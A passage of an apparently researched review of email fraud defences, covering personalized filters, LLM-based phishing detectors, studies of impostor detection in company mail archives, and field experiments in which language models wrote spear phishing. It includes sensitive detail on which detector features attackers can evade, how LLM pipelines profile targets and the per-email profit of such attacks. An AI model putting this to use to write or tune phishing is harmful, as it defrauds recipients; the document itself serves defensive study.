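The odds are the number of spam messages divided by the number of legitimate ones. This leaves out a constant that is the same for everyone. A user whose mail is 80% spam has odds of 4, which lowers the threshold by 1.4, while for a user whose mail is 20% spam the threshold rises by 1.4. The filter can therefore block a newsletter for one user and deliver the same newsletter to the other.

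One experiment compared filters on 1.9 million messages from senders with a mixed record, most of them presumed to be gray mail. At a false positive rate of 10%, using the user's own mail raised recall from 38.2% to 60.8%. When simulated users reported only a fifth of the spam that reached them, recall rose from 37% to 43%.

These are large gains, but they come from knowing the user's tastes. Everyone at the building firm, including the bookkeeper, would agree that a forged invoice is unwanted, so a record of who likes newsletters would not help catch it.

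### Giving a language model the user's past mail

Al Barwani, Korba and Anwar (2026), in *User-Centric Phishing Detection*, tested a detector that uses retrieval, much like the one in the bookkeeper's example.

The detector first converts the subject, sender and body of each old legitimate email into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It stores these in a searchable index. When a new email arrives, the detector calculates its embedding q and compares it with each stored embedding v by cosine similarity:

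similarity = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

This similarity score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The detector retrieves the five most similar old emails. It also sends the sender's domain and any links to VirusTotal, a service that checks them with about 75 security tools.

The prompt contains the new email, the five old ones and a summary of the reputation data. It instructs the language model to act as an expert on phishing and give a verdict, a phishing score from 0 to 10 and a short reason.

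Al Barwani and colleagues tested four openly available models on 250 legitimate and 250 phishing emails, with and without the added context.

| Model | False positives without context | With context | Recall without context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 12% | 4% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | 6% | 100% | 98% |
| Mistral Saba | 35.6% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40% | 32% | 100% | 100% |

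With the context, every model raised fewer false alarms, but none caught more phishing. Llama 4 Scout, the best of them, went from 30 false alarms to 10 on the 250 legitimate emails.

This test suggests that private context prevents false alarms, but it can't show whether context also helps to catch phishing. Three of the models caught every phishing email without context, and Llama 4 Scout missed only five, which left little room for context to improve detection. The phishing emails came from public collections and internal security feeds. Nobody had written them to imitate these users' suppliers or colleagues, the kind of attack where private knowledge should matter most.

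### Whether the user's history made the difference

The fall in false alarms is better supported because it appeared in all four models, but the user's history may not have caused it. The detector added both the old emails and the reputation data to the prompt, and a clean report on a sender's domain could alone make a model less likely to flag a legitimate email. Al Barwani and colleagues did not test the two separately and left such comparisons for later work.

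It is also doubtful that the retrieval was personal. The paper describes a design that searches the user's own history, but the index in the experiment held the legitimate emails from the training data. These came from several people's personal and institutional mailboxes, and the paper describes no separate index for each person. A lecturer's email may therefore have brought up a colleague's old mail. If so, the experiment measured the value of knowing an organization's mail, or perhaps just of seeing some genuine mail.

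All five retrieved emails were legitimate, which could make a model less suspicious whatever they contained. Because the phishing was so easy to recognize, a general drop in suspicion would reduce false alarms while barely lowering recall. The natural control would be to give the model five legitimate emails from a stranger's mailbox. If false alarms fell just as much, the reduction could not be attributed to the user's history.

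Al Barwani and colleagues also removed some of the most useful private knowledge when they prepared the emails. To protect privacy, they hid the part of each address before the @ sign. They also stripped out quoted replies and ignored attachments. For the bookkeeper, that could remove the clerk's address, the thread about the late delivery and the invoice itself. A detector with access to all of these might do better than theirs.

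### False alarms at a realistic base rate

Half the test emails were phishing, so 96% of Llama 4 Scout's flags were correct with context. Suppose instead that one email in 1,000 is phishing. Without context, the share of correct flags is

0.98 × 0.001 / (0.98 × 0.001 + 0.12 × 0.999) = 0.8%

and with a false positive rate of 4% it is 2.4%. In 100,000 emails, the model catches 98 of the 100 phishing emails either way, but its false alarms fall from about 12,000 to about 4,000.

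For a bookkeeper who receives 50 emails a day, that means two false alarms a day instead of six, while a real phishing email arrives about once every three weeks. Most people would stop reading the warnings well before one arrived. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, forty times lower than the best result in the study. A test with 250 legitimate emails is too small to confirm a rate that low, because a detector that raised no false alarms in the test could still have a false positive rate as high as 1.2%.

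### Trading false alarms for recall

A defender who has reduced false alarms can lower the threshold to catch more phishing. Plotting recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only moves the filter along this curve, while information that better separates genuine from forged mail raises the curve.

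Suppose a detector gives each email a suspicion score from 0 to 10, and using the user's history lowers the scores of genuine emails but not those of phishing emails.

| Flag emails that score at least | Phishing caught | Genuine mail flagged without history | Genuine mail flagged with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 7 | 60% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 80% | 2% | 0.5% |

If the firm tolerates false alarms on 0.1% of genuine mail, it must set the threshold at 9 without the history but can lower it to 7 with the history. The lower threshold raises recall from 40% to 60%, although the history did not raise the score of any phishing email.

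Cormack and Mojdeh's personal filter shows the same trade-off on real mail. When it could flag up to 4.24% of the private user's legitimate messages as spam, it missed 0.04% of the actual spam. With a limit of 0.25%, it missed 0.65%, while SpamAssassin missed 16.70% at the same limit.

Using a user's mail history to help a detector accept genuine mail works only if the history doesn't also make it accept forged mail. A forged invoice from the timber supplier will probably retrieve five of the supplier's genuine invoices. A model that looks for a general resemblance will then rate the forgery as safer, while one that compares account numbers will rate it as more suspicious. Al Barwani and colleagues could not tell from their phishing emails which of these a model does, because few of the emails are likely to have resembled the users' real correspondence so closely.

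### Setting the threshold with one's own mail

An organization's own mail also helps it decide where to set the threshold. Many organizations have no labelled collection of their legitimate mail, partly because of privacy rules, so they use a public one. To measure what can go wrong, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *CyberCane*, set the thresholds of several trained detectors to flag 1% of legitimate mail in older public collections. They then ran the detectors on DataPhish 2025, a newer collection of emails written by people and language models.

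The detectors flagged between 20.2% and 22.9% of the legitimate mail. A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of the planned 100. The detectors still gave most phishing higher scores than legitimate mail, but the threshold was too low. When Hakim and colleagues set it using legitimate mail from the new collection, false alarms stayed near 1%.

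They suggest that this happens because one phishing campaign reaches many organizations, while each organization's legitimate mail is different. That would explain why a defender's own mail helps first with false alarms, since it mostly shows what genuine messages look like. Their own detector, CyberCane, avoids much of the problem by using some fixed rules and scoring emails on their similarity to known phishing. It caught 86.4% of phishing and flagged 5.4% of legitimate mail. That false alarm rate is a big improvement for an organization with no labelled mail, but it is still more than five times the intended limit.

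### Other detectors with a memory

Several recent detectors store context, though not always the user's past correspondence. *ORACLE* (2026) describes one that monitors a person's use of phone apps for scams and keeps a record of each contact. Its accuracy rose quickly as it accumulated scam-related memories, then levelled off. If the same is true of mail, a handful of relevant old messages may provide most of the benefit of a four-year archive.

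The detector in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tracks long conversations, including who someone has claimed to be. This could help against an attacker posing as a supplier who starts with harmless questions and asks for money three emails later. But the memory covers only the suspicious conversation, not the user's earlier dealings with the real supplier. PiMRef, which Liu and colleagues built, checks a sender's claimed identity against facts found on the web and needs no user history.

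### The privacy cost of personal context

Al Barwani and colleagues ran their detection models through a cloud service, which received five old emails with each new one. For a bookkeeper who gets 50 emails a day, the firm would send out up to 250 old emails daily, many of them repeatedly. The added exposure is smaller if the mail provider runs the model, since it already stores the mailbox.

Removing sensitive details before sending anything limits the exposure. Hakim and colleagues mask names, telephone numbers and any run of six or more digits. That would hide the supplier's account number and the clerk's name, the two facts that best reveal that the invoice is forged. In *One Size Fits All?*, Wang, Cheung and colleagues (2025) propose letting users choose how much to remove from phone call transcripts before a cloud model checks them for scams. They warn that removing too much makes detection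 worse. A masking program could preserve more by replacing each account number with its own consistent label. The cloud model could then detect that the new invoice has a different account from the old ones without receiving either number.

Running the detector on the firm's own computers keeps the mail private but usually means using a smaller model. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with only 4.5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, that scored within 1 to 2.5 points of much larger models on a standard accuracy measure. *Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models* (2025) found that general-purpose models with about 3 billion parameters did poorly on phishing email until they were trained further.

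Comparing an email with five old ones is harder than judging it alone, and Gemma 2 9B, the smallest model in Al Barwani and colleagues' test, benefited least from the added context. One model is weak evidence, but it suggests that a firm may not get the full value of its private mail from a model small enough for it to run easily.

A firm could also divide the work between two models. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, Salemi and Zamani (2026) had a large cloud model draft answers to personal questions without access to the user's profile. A small model on the user's device, which had the profile, checked the draft a few words at a time and corrected it. The answers were 90.3% to 95.7% as good as when the cloud model had the whole profile, and the small model wrote only about 9% of the text.

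That result may not carry over to fraud detection. Most of a personalized answer can come from a model that knows nothing about the user, but the verdict on the forged invoice may depend entirely on one private fact that only the local model can check. Checking it doesn't take a large model, since an ordinary program on the bookkeeper's computer could compare the account number with those on earlier invoices.

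## Studies of company mail archives: spotting impostors from past correspondence

Besides account numbers, the bookkeeper's mailbox shows which address the supplier's clerk writes from, whom the clerk copies in, when the emails arrive and which servers they pass through. An impostor who gets the text of an invoice right may still get these details wrong. Between 2014 and 2019, researchers used company mail archives to measure how often a filter that checks such details can catch impostors, and how much genuine mail it flags by mistake.

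### Ranking the strangest emails

In *Detecting credential spearphishing attacks in enterprise settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues studied nearly four years of mail logs from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The simplest way to use such logs, flagging every sender who had never written before, would raise many alerts because about 40% of sender names appeared in only one email. Even flagging only the new names that never became regular correspondents would have raised over 1.1 million alerts.

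Flagging familiar names at new addresses would have been no better. Of the names that appeared in at least 100 emails, 52% appeared with more than one address, and about 1.35 million emails came from an address the named sender had not used before. Some people wrote from personal accounts, some shared a common name, and some organizations had separate addresses for help and donations.

Ho, Sharma and colleagues therefore combined the sender's history with the link's. Their detector looked only at emails whose links someone had clicked, about 2 million of the 372 million. It checked how often employees had visited the linked site before, and how long the first visit had preceded the email. It also checked two facts about the sender, including how many days that name and address had previously appeared together.

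The detector then ranked the emails by score. An email's score is the number of other emails that it is at least as suspicious as on every measure. The table gives an invented example with two measures, where lower numbers are more suspicious.

| Clicked email | Earlier visits to the linked site | Days on which the sender had written before | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice from an unknown "IT Support" | 0 | 0 | 3 |
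| Regular newsletter with a link to a new site | 0 | 200 | 1 |
| New customer with a link to a popular site | 5,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Colleague with a link to the office calendar | 9,000 | 300 | 0 |

If the security staff have time for only one alert, it will be the notice, because the newsletter and the new customer are each unusual in only one way and so score low. Standard anomaly detection flags anything rare, including harmless cases such as an employee who always logs in from a distant town. With the same measures and number of alerts, the ranking found 17 of the 19 spear phishing campaigns, while the best of three standard methods found 4.

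The laboratory's staff allowed ten alerts a day, or about 700 alerts for every campaign. They could still review a month's alerts in under 15 minutes, because they could dismiss 98% of them in about two seconds each by looking at the subject, sender and link.

The detector's score of 17 out of 19 campaigns probably overstates its recall, because the researchers had discovered 12 of them by reviewing alerts from earlier versions of it. It caught six of the seven the laboratory already knew about. Both missed campaigns came from senders with no history. In one, the attacker hosted the fake login page on Dropbox, a file-sharing service, so the link had a good reputation.

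The detector worked as well with three months of mail history as with six. With only one month, it missed one more campaign and raised 18 alerts on a typical day instead of 7.

### Writing and sending habits

Stringhini and Thonnard (2014), in *That Ain't You*, tried to recognize intruders who send mail from an employee's account. Their program, IdentityMailer, checks each email before it leaves the company. It learns how the employee writes, including how often they use each of 344 function words such as "although". It also learns when they send mail, whom they write to and habits such as adding a signature. If an email doesn't match these patterns, the sender must confirm their identity, for example with a code from their phone.

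Stringhini and Thonnard tested the program on 126,075 emails from 148 Enron employees. For a sender with 1,000 past emails, it wrongly flagged one in 12 genuine emails and missed about 10% of emails written by other people. For a sender with 8,000, it wrongly flagged one in 58 and missed about 4%. At 33 emails a day, the first sender would have to confirm their identity almost three times a day, and the second about once every two days.

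Writing style alone was much less reliable. With 1,000 past emails, a version that used only style flagged 22% of genuine mail. Earlier research had found that identifying an author takes about 250 words, and half of the Enron emails had fewer than 100.

The researchers also simulated an intruder who had read the employee's sent mail. In the most successful version, the intruder wrote to the employee's most frequent contact at the employee's busiest time and used the employee's 20 most common words at their usual rate. This raised the share of attacks that got through by only 8.4 percentage points, to about 18% for an employee with 1,000 past emails. For 65 of the 148 employees, IdentityMailer caught more attacks with the imitation than without it.

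The intruder did not know which habits mattered. An employee may write "please" constantly, but if everyone in the company does, the word is little help in identifying who wrote an email. IdentityMailer compared each employee's emails with their colleagues', and an intruder with one mailbox has little of the colleagues' mail. Stringhini and Thonnard concede that someone who broke into many accounts could repeat the comparison. An intruder with a language model might not need to, because the model can imitate a whole style, including the distinctive habits, without first identifying them.

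The test may also have made the program look better than it is. The attack emails came from customers of a security company, and the researchers only changed the sender to an Enron employee. The program could have detected many of them from their unfamiliar vocabulary and recipients.

### Strangers using an employee's name

Questioning one email in 58 may be tolerable when the sender can enter a code, but a filter on incoming mail must question far fewer. Cidon, Gavish and colleagues (2019), in *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise*, achieved a far lower rate on a narrower problem. Business email compromise is fraud in which the attacker poses as someone in the company, often the chief executive, to obtain a payment or confidential information. About 60% of the attacks they sampled contained no link, so a detector that relies on links would miss them.

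The detector BEC-Guard works in two stages. The first compares only the sender and reply addresses with the company's past mail, for example by counting how often the sender's name has appeared with that address. The second analyzes the text and checks the links of any email the first stage flags. The table shows the results on emails from several hundred organizations.

| Stages used | Attacks caught | Alerts that were correct | Legitimate emails flagged |
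|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses only | 100% | 11.7% | 1 in 6,300 |
| Addresses, then text and links | 96.9% | 98.2% | 1 in 5.26 million |

In a company with 10,000 employees who each receive 100 emails a day, the first stage alone would raise about 160 false alarms a day, while both stages together would raise about one every five days.

Most of the first stage's false alarms came from employees writing from personal or university accounts. The company's history can show that an address is unfamiliar, but the detector needed the message's content to tell an impostor from a finance director working at home. Its low false alarm rate therefore depends on content that an attacker can rewrite. The second stage had learned phrases such as "urgent response", and it missed an attack that asked for gift cards because no attack in its training mail had done so.

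The 100% in the first row is also less impressive than it looks, because Cidon and colleagues found the attacks for their test by searching for employees' names with unusual addresses, which is close to what the first stage does. They also examined five organizations that had reported missed attacks. In the month of those reports, BEC-Guard caught 60 attacks and missed five, two of which impersonated someone outside the company. BEC-Guard kept a history only of employees' names and addresses, so it would not have protected the bookkeeper from a false timber supplier. Cidon and colleagues suggest adding outsiders who write regularly to that history.

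### Attackers who have seen some of the sender's mail

In *Reading Between The Lines*, Gascon, Ullrich and colleagues (2018) tested a filter closer to what the bookkeeper needs. It learns a profile of every sender in one person's mailbox, including outsiders, and ignores the emails' content. They measured how well it worked against attackers who had seen different amounts of mail from the sender or the sender's company. Of the archive studies, this one comes closest to measuring the information advantage.

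The filter uses traits in the structure of an email. Some come from the sender's behaviour, such as how many files they attach and whether they copy in other people. Others come from the mail program, such as the order of the header lines. The rest come from delivery, such as the chain of servers and their time zones. An average email had 69 of these traits. The filter measures the distance between two emails x and y by counting the traits that only one of them has:

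distance(x, y) = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Here xᵢ is 1 if email x has trait i and 0 if it doesn't. Most senders in a mailbox differed from one another by more than 40 traits on average.

Gascon and colleagues tried two ways of using the traits. The nearest-neighbour version finds the stored emails most similar to the new one and predicts the sender by majority vote among them. If the predicted sender doesn't match the new email's sender address, the filter flags it. This works even if the sender has written only once before. The other version uses a support vector machine, the linear classifier from the game experiments, and requires at least five emails from each sender.

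They tested both on 760,603 emails from 17,381 senders in 92 mailboxes. To simulate a forgery, they took a real email and changed its sender to someone the mailbox owner knew. For an attacker with no knowledge of that person, they used emails unconnected to them. For one who had seen mail from the person's company, they used a colleague's emails to other recipients. For one who had seen the person's own mail, they used that person's emails to other recipients. The table shows how many forgeries each version caught at two false positive rates.

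| What the attacker has seen | Nearest neighbour, 0.01% | Support vector machine, 0.01% | Nearest neighbour, 10% | Support vector machine, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mail from the sender or the sender's company | 90.9% | 92.4% | 91.9% | 92.9% |
| Mail from someone else at the sender's company | 72.7% | 78.1% | 78.4% | 84.1% |
| Mail from the sender | 48.1% | 30.1% | 53.2% | 33.9% |

The filter's advantage depended heavily on which mail the attacker had seen. A colleague's mail helped the attacker somewhat, but an attacker with the sender's own mail got more than half of the forgeries past the filter. The total variation distance between genuine and forged mail limits recall, so the better result in each row sets a minimum for that distance. The minimum is about 0.92 for an attacker with no knowledge, 0.78 for one with a colleague's mail and 0.48 for one with the sender's mail.

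When the attacker had the sender's mail, allowing a thousand times as many false alarms raised recall by only four or five percentage points. The remaining forgeries looked so much like the sender's genuine mail that moving the threshold could not separate the two.

A longer history did not help against this attacker either. As the filter collected more emails from a sender, its profile of that sender became more varied, and a forgery based on the sender's own mail matched it more easily. Gascon and colleagues suggest retraining on only the most recent emails when the risk is high. The last few months of the bookkeeper's mail could therefore be more useful for spotting a forgery than four years of it.

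Attackers can also get samples of this mail quite easily. A criminal can email the timber supplier to ask for a quotation, and the reply will reveal traits of the supplier's mail system, as well as the clerk's own traits if the clerk replies in person. Knowing these traits therefore gives the defender little information advantage.

However, the simulated attacker had more than a copied email, because the emails that stood in for the most informed attacker's forgeries had travelled through the sender's own servers. A criminal can write false entries for earlier servers into an email's header, but can't remove or change the entries that later servers add. Delivery traits also had the most influence on the support vector machine's decisions, so the filter would probably catch more than 30% to 48% of forgeries from a criminal who had a copied email but no access to the supplier's mail system.

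The experiment left out anyone who had written only once, so it did not test mail from strangers. It also assumed that the attacker could use the sender's exact address. This was reasonable for that archive because only 4.3% of its emails carried a DKIM signature, which lets the receiving server check that the sending domain approved the message. Where domains sign their mail and receiving servers reject messages that fail the check, an attacker can't forge the exact address but can still use a similar address with no history or steal the real account.

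### Attackers who control the sender's account

An attacker who hijacks an employee's account sends mail from the right address, through the right servers and with a valid signature. The attacker can also read the owner's past mail, so the defender's knowledge of it is no longer private. In 2019, Ho, Cidon and colleagues studied this kind of attack, called lateral phishing, in 113 million employee emails from 92 organizations. They found 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organizations. Of 69 organizations chosen at random, 10 had at least one incident in seven months.

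Their detector used five features. The table shows how much each contributed to its decisions, with all the contributions adding up to 1.

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Rank of the linked site in a public list of popular sites | 0.42 |
| Number of recipients | 0.34 |
| Similarity of the recipient list to earlier ones in the organization | 0.17 |
| Words common in phishing | 0.06 |
| How often employees had recently sent links to that site | 0.01 |

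The two features that used the organization's own history together contributed only 0.18. Employees' past links added almost nothing, because a site that was rare in the organization was nearly always rare everywhere. For this kind of attack, a public list of websites was more useful than private knowledge.

On later mail, the detector caught 96 of 110 incidents and raised just over 300 false alarms in 87 million emails. It was designed for phishing with links, and most of the incidents it missed used attachments. The true recall is probably lower, because the researchers knew only of attacks that someone had reported or one of their methods had found. A carefully written email to two or three people could have gone unreported and undetected.

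The hijackers rarely used the private knowledge they had stolen. Only 7% of the 180 incidents had content specific to the organization or recipient, and only three addressed the recipient by name. In most incidents, the hijackers claimed there was a document to open or a problem with the recipient's account. More than 94% of the hijackers wrote to over 100 people. At the median, they took over one new account for every 542 colleagues they contacted.

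About a quarter of the hijackers who received replies did take the trouble to write back and reassure the recipient, and some deleted the evidence within seconds. They may have avoided personal messages because reading a mailbox and writing to each contact took too much time for what it earned, but a language model can do both quickly. A hijacker who wrote to three close contacts about a real project and asked them to pay into a new account would not trigger the two features that contributed most to detection, because the email would have few recipients and no link.

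The defender would then need evidence from outside the email. The detector at the Berkeley laboratory caught both lateral campaigns there by checking whether the sender had logged in from an unusual city. Cidon and colleagues suggest looking for new mailbox rules that delete outgoing messages, and Ho and colleagues suggest looking for unusual searches of old mail. The provider's records of how the owner uses the account are also private knowledge, and a thief can't change them even after reading every email.

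### What a language model can imitate

None of these studies tested attacks written by language models. Later work suggests that a model can copy a person's style well enough to fool people, though not always programs.

*It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small, openly available model on about 75 of one person's emails. Human evaluators who had been told to be suspicious still rated more than half of the model's emails genuine. The training takes a few hours on a graphics card that costs about $1,200, and a stolen mailbox usually contains far more than 75 emails.

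Programs that compare styles were harder to fool with simple methods. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six models to imitate 100 product reviewers. A separate program represented each text's style as a list of numbers. Two reviews by the same author were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different authors 0.37. An imitation counted as successful if it was less than about 0.26 from the original.

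Most of the models had difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but largely by copying sentences and phrases from the author's reviews. Copying might be good enough for a criminal, but a filter with the same past emails could search for the copied passages. The tests used models available in January 2026, and Gupta and Ishihara recommend repeating such tests as models improve.

Other results conflict. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's imitations did not get past established programs for checking authorship. But Gupta and Ishihara also describe work by Alperin and colleagues in which more elaborate attacks succeeded up to 78% of the time. The most likely explanation is that Zeng and Nini only prompted the model, while Alperin and colleagues put more effort into designing attacks against the programs.

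Email may also be one of the easier kinds of writing to imitate. According to Gupta and Ishihara, the four models tested in *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) imitated emails and news articles better than blogs and forum posts. In their own work, Gupta and Ishihara found that models imitated authors best when the samples were consistent in style. IdentityMailer also worked best for people with consistent habits, so the people a style profile protects best may be the easiest to imitate.

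The most direct successor to IdentityMailer, *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (Dube, 2025), does not settle whether a defender's private knowledge outweighs an attacker's language model. Dube trained a separate classifier for each of two Enron employees and reported high accuracy, but the language model that wrote the fakes was told to rewrite real emails in the style of the *New York Times*. The classifiers therefore learned to distinguish an employee's writing from newspaper-style prose, which is much easier than recognizing a deliberate imitation of that employee.

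The table separates what an attacker can get from a language model from what the attacker must get elsewhere.

| Signal in past mail | Can a language model supply it? | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Style, tone and topic | Largely | Samples of the sender's mail |
| Time of sending and choice of recipients | It can suggest them | The sender's habits, or a good guess |
| Server route and domain signature | No | Access to the sender's account or mail system |
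| Past exchanges with the recipient | No | The sender's account, or time to build up a new history |

The time an email is sent can be a weak sign of an impostor even if a language model can't fake it. In the study by Ho and colleagues, hijackers without a language model's help sent their phishing within the account owner's usual hours in 147 of 165 incidents from accounts in regular use. Timing could therefore help a filter with only a small share of attacks.

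The server route and domain signature are much harder to fake without access to the account, but they do not stop a criminal who signs mail from a similar domain. That criminal, however, has no past correspondence with the bookkeeper.

Ho, Sharma et al. and Cidon et al. both expected the effort of building up a history of harmless emails to discourage attackers. A language model reduces that effort, but someone may still notice a colleague's name on an unfamiliar address and ask the colleague about it. An attacker who poses as a new customer avoids that risk, because the recipient has nobody else to ask.

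## Field experiments: phishing written by language models and sent to people

An attacker who writes as a stranger needs a believable reason to write, and public information about the recipient can provide one. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, measured how much of this information a program could find and how many more people clicked when a language model used it. They sent test phishing messages to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's regular security training.

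### From an email address to a personal message

The researchers started with a list of staff email addresses, which an outsider could collect. A web search for each address found public information about its owner in 4,010 cases (51.8%). The other 3,731 employees could receive only generic phishing.

That share could be higher for a more persistent attacker, because the program used only the first five search results for each address and skipped sites that are harder to search automatically, such as LinkedIn and Facebook. It could be lower outside universities, which publish a lot about their staff. A building firm, for example, may publish nothing about its bookkeeper.

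Language models then picked out the passages about each address's owner, combined them into a profile, chose the most suitable of 12 invented senders and wrote an email from that sender. The senders were outsiders with something to offer an academic, such as a conference, a training course or a joint research project. All the models were openly available and ran on a single graphics card. Preparing 4,010 emails took about 50 hours and cost about $120, or $0.03 per email.

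For comparison, a senior researcher with experience of phishing wrote phishing emails by hand to 100 randomly chosen employees. The researcher had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write, and used the same invented senders. Other employees received one of two generic emails, either a hand-written notice to change a password or a staff survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

| Kind of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
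|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized, written by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalized, written by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by hand | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The first rate is a share of the emails sent. As a share of the emails delivered, like the other rates, it is 10.4%.

### What the personal details added

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization almost tripled the click rate. Much of that difference arises because most recipients of generic phishing had no public profile, and people without one clicked less. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees with public profiles. In that group, 6.8% of those sent the model's survey invitation clicked, compared with 4.9% of those sent the password notice.

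The models' personalized emails therefore did about one and a half times as well as the generic email from a model, and about twice as well as the generic one written by hand. The survey invitation got only 18 clicks from this group, so the first difference could be due to chance. The emails also differed in subject, and some people may find a conference more tempting than a survey.

The researcher's hand-written emails got more than twice the models' click rate, though the researcher had no better sources. This shows that the models left much of the value of the public information unused. With 99 emails delivered, the true rate for this writer could be from about 17% to 34%, still well above the models' rate. In this experiment, an attacker would have gained more from making better use of the public information than from having it in the first place.

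### Why longer profiles did not help

Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients of model-written personalized emails into three groups by the length of the profile that the models had produced. People with long profiles clicked 6.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for those with short profiles and 12.1% for those with medium ones. One might expect the opposite, that people with more public information would be easier to deceive.

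The researchers attribute this to how the models handled long profiles. A model given only a few facts about someone repeated them in the email almost word for word, but a model given many paraphrased them and drifted towards other topics, which made the email less specific. Of the emails based on long profiles, 70% shared few or none of the profile's most frequent words, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones.

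These differences seem too small to explain why the click rate halved. On another measure, the typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a short one. Because long profiles contain more words, the emails to people who had them probably included more personal detail.

Differences among the recipients may explain part of the result. People with long profiles are likely to include senior academics, who receive many unsolicited invitations and may have learned to ignore them. If so, generic phishing should also have worked less well on people with long profiles. It did, slightly, but only about 90 of them received each generic email, which is too few to settle the question.

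Under either explanation, the attacker gains only a limited amount from researching a target. But if the models were the cause, that limit may not last. In a small trial by Czybik and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote noticeably better profiles than their local models, and current models are much stronger than any they used.

### One flagged email in 3,949

Czybik and colleagues report that the university's commercial spam filter and its threat management system flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. This is the experiment's most direct evidence about filtering, but it is hard to interpret because the researchers' server was whitelisted during the campaign, so the filter let its mail through. The figure must therefore come from a separate test or from verdicts that the filter recorded without acting on them. The researchers do not explain which, and no group in the experiment had 3,949 members.

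The test emails also lacked some of the evidence found in real attacks. Their links led to a harmless training page, so a filter that followed them would have found nothing malicious. A criminal's link leads to a fake login page or a harmful file, although a newly registered site may also have a clean record for its first few hours.

Even if the figure is accurate, it describes a general commercial filter, and nothing in the paper suggests that the filter compared the emails with each employee's past mail. That comparison probably wouldn't have helped much, because nearly all the personalized emails were first contacts from outsiders. It might even have made the forged conference invitation look safer if the employee often received real ones.

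Knowledge pooled across mailboxes would have been more useful. Czybik and colleagues point out that the filter could have recognized the campaign by its sender names, because the same few invented people wrote to thousands of employees. An attacker could avoid this by inventing more senders, but would then need more addresses and perhaps more domains.

### Volunteers who clicked five times as often

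Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, got a much higher click rate from a similar attack. They divided 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, into four groups of about 25. One group received ordinary spam that the researchers had toned down until mail programs accepted it. Another received emails about a research project, written by human experts. For the other two groups, a program based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet researched each person and wrote them an email. The researchers could correct the emails for one of these two groups.

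| Kind of email | Braunschweig | Heiding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3.7% to 4.1% | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 24.2% | 54% |
| Personalized by models | 10.0% | 54% |
| Personalized by models, corrected by people | – | 56% |

The two groups of recipients had different expectations. The Braunschweig employees hadn't asked for any emails, and the university had warned them a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming. In exchange for a $5 gift card or donation, the volunteers had signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. Someone who has agreed to receive relevant emails has a good reason to open one about their own research.

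The volunteers had also told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made it easier for the program to find the right person, even someone with a common name. The program produced an accurate and sufficiently detailed profile in 88% of cases. In 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it described someone else. An attacker who starts with only an email address should expect more mistakes.

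Better models probably explain some of the difference, but they can't explain it all. The generic and expert emails also did two to three times as well with the volunteers as in Braunschweig, and no model wrote the expert emails in either experiment. The models' personalized emails did about five times as well. It is therefore plausible that the setting raised all the rates two- or threefold, and that stronger models and better information roughly doubled the rate for the models' personalized emails again.

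The tie between the models and the human experts is uncertain. The fully automated group had only 26 people, so its 54% click rate is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%. A formatting error also expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received those emails clicked, compared with about 38% of the other 13. The experts also wrote about one broad project that would suit many researchers, while the models wrote about each person's own work.

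Still, the models had improved. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of the emails from their 2024 system needed no changes, compared with 25% from a system they had tested in 2023. Both field experiments used models that are now well out of date, so their click rates are a poor guide to what a current model could achieve.

### The price of a personal message

Heiding and colleagues' automated emails cost about four cents each, close to the three cents in Braunschweig. The same research and writing took them about 34 minutes per recipient by hand. The researcher in Braunschweig took seven minutes per email, or almost half an hour of skilled work per click, while the models' emails there cost about 30 cents per click.

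To find out when such an attack pays, Heiding and colleagues multiplied three quantities:

expected revenue per email = P(click) × P(payment | click) × amount gained

They assumed that each payment brings in $136, based on an industry estimate. Nobody has good data on how many clicks lead to a payment, so they used the median rate at which visitors to ordinary commercial websites become customers, 2.35%. With a click rate of 54%, an email brings in about $1.72 on average. After subtracting five cents for the model and the sending domain, and about four cents for a minute of the attacker's time at the world's average wage, the profit is about $1.63 per email.

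They also estimated that building the program would cost $16,120 in labor. At a profit of $1.63 per email, the attacker would recover this after writing to 9,878 people. With the Braunschweig click rate of 10%, the profit falls to 23 cents per email and the attacker would need about 69,000 targets. These results depend heavily on guesses about payment, but a criminal who can collect addresses from many organizations could reach even the larger number of people.

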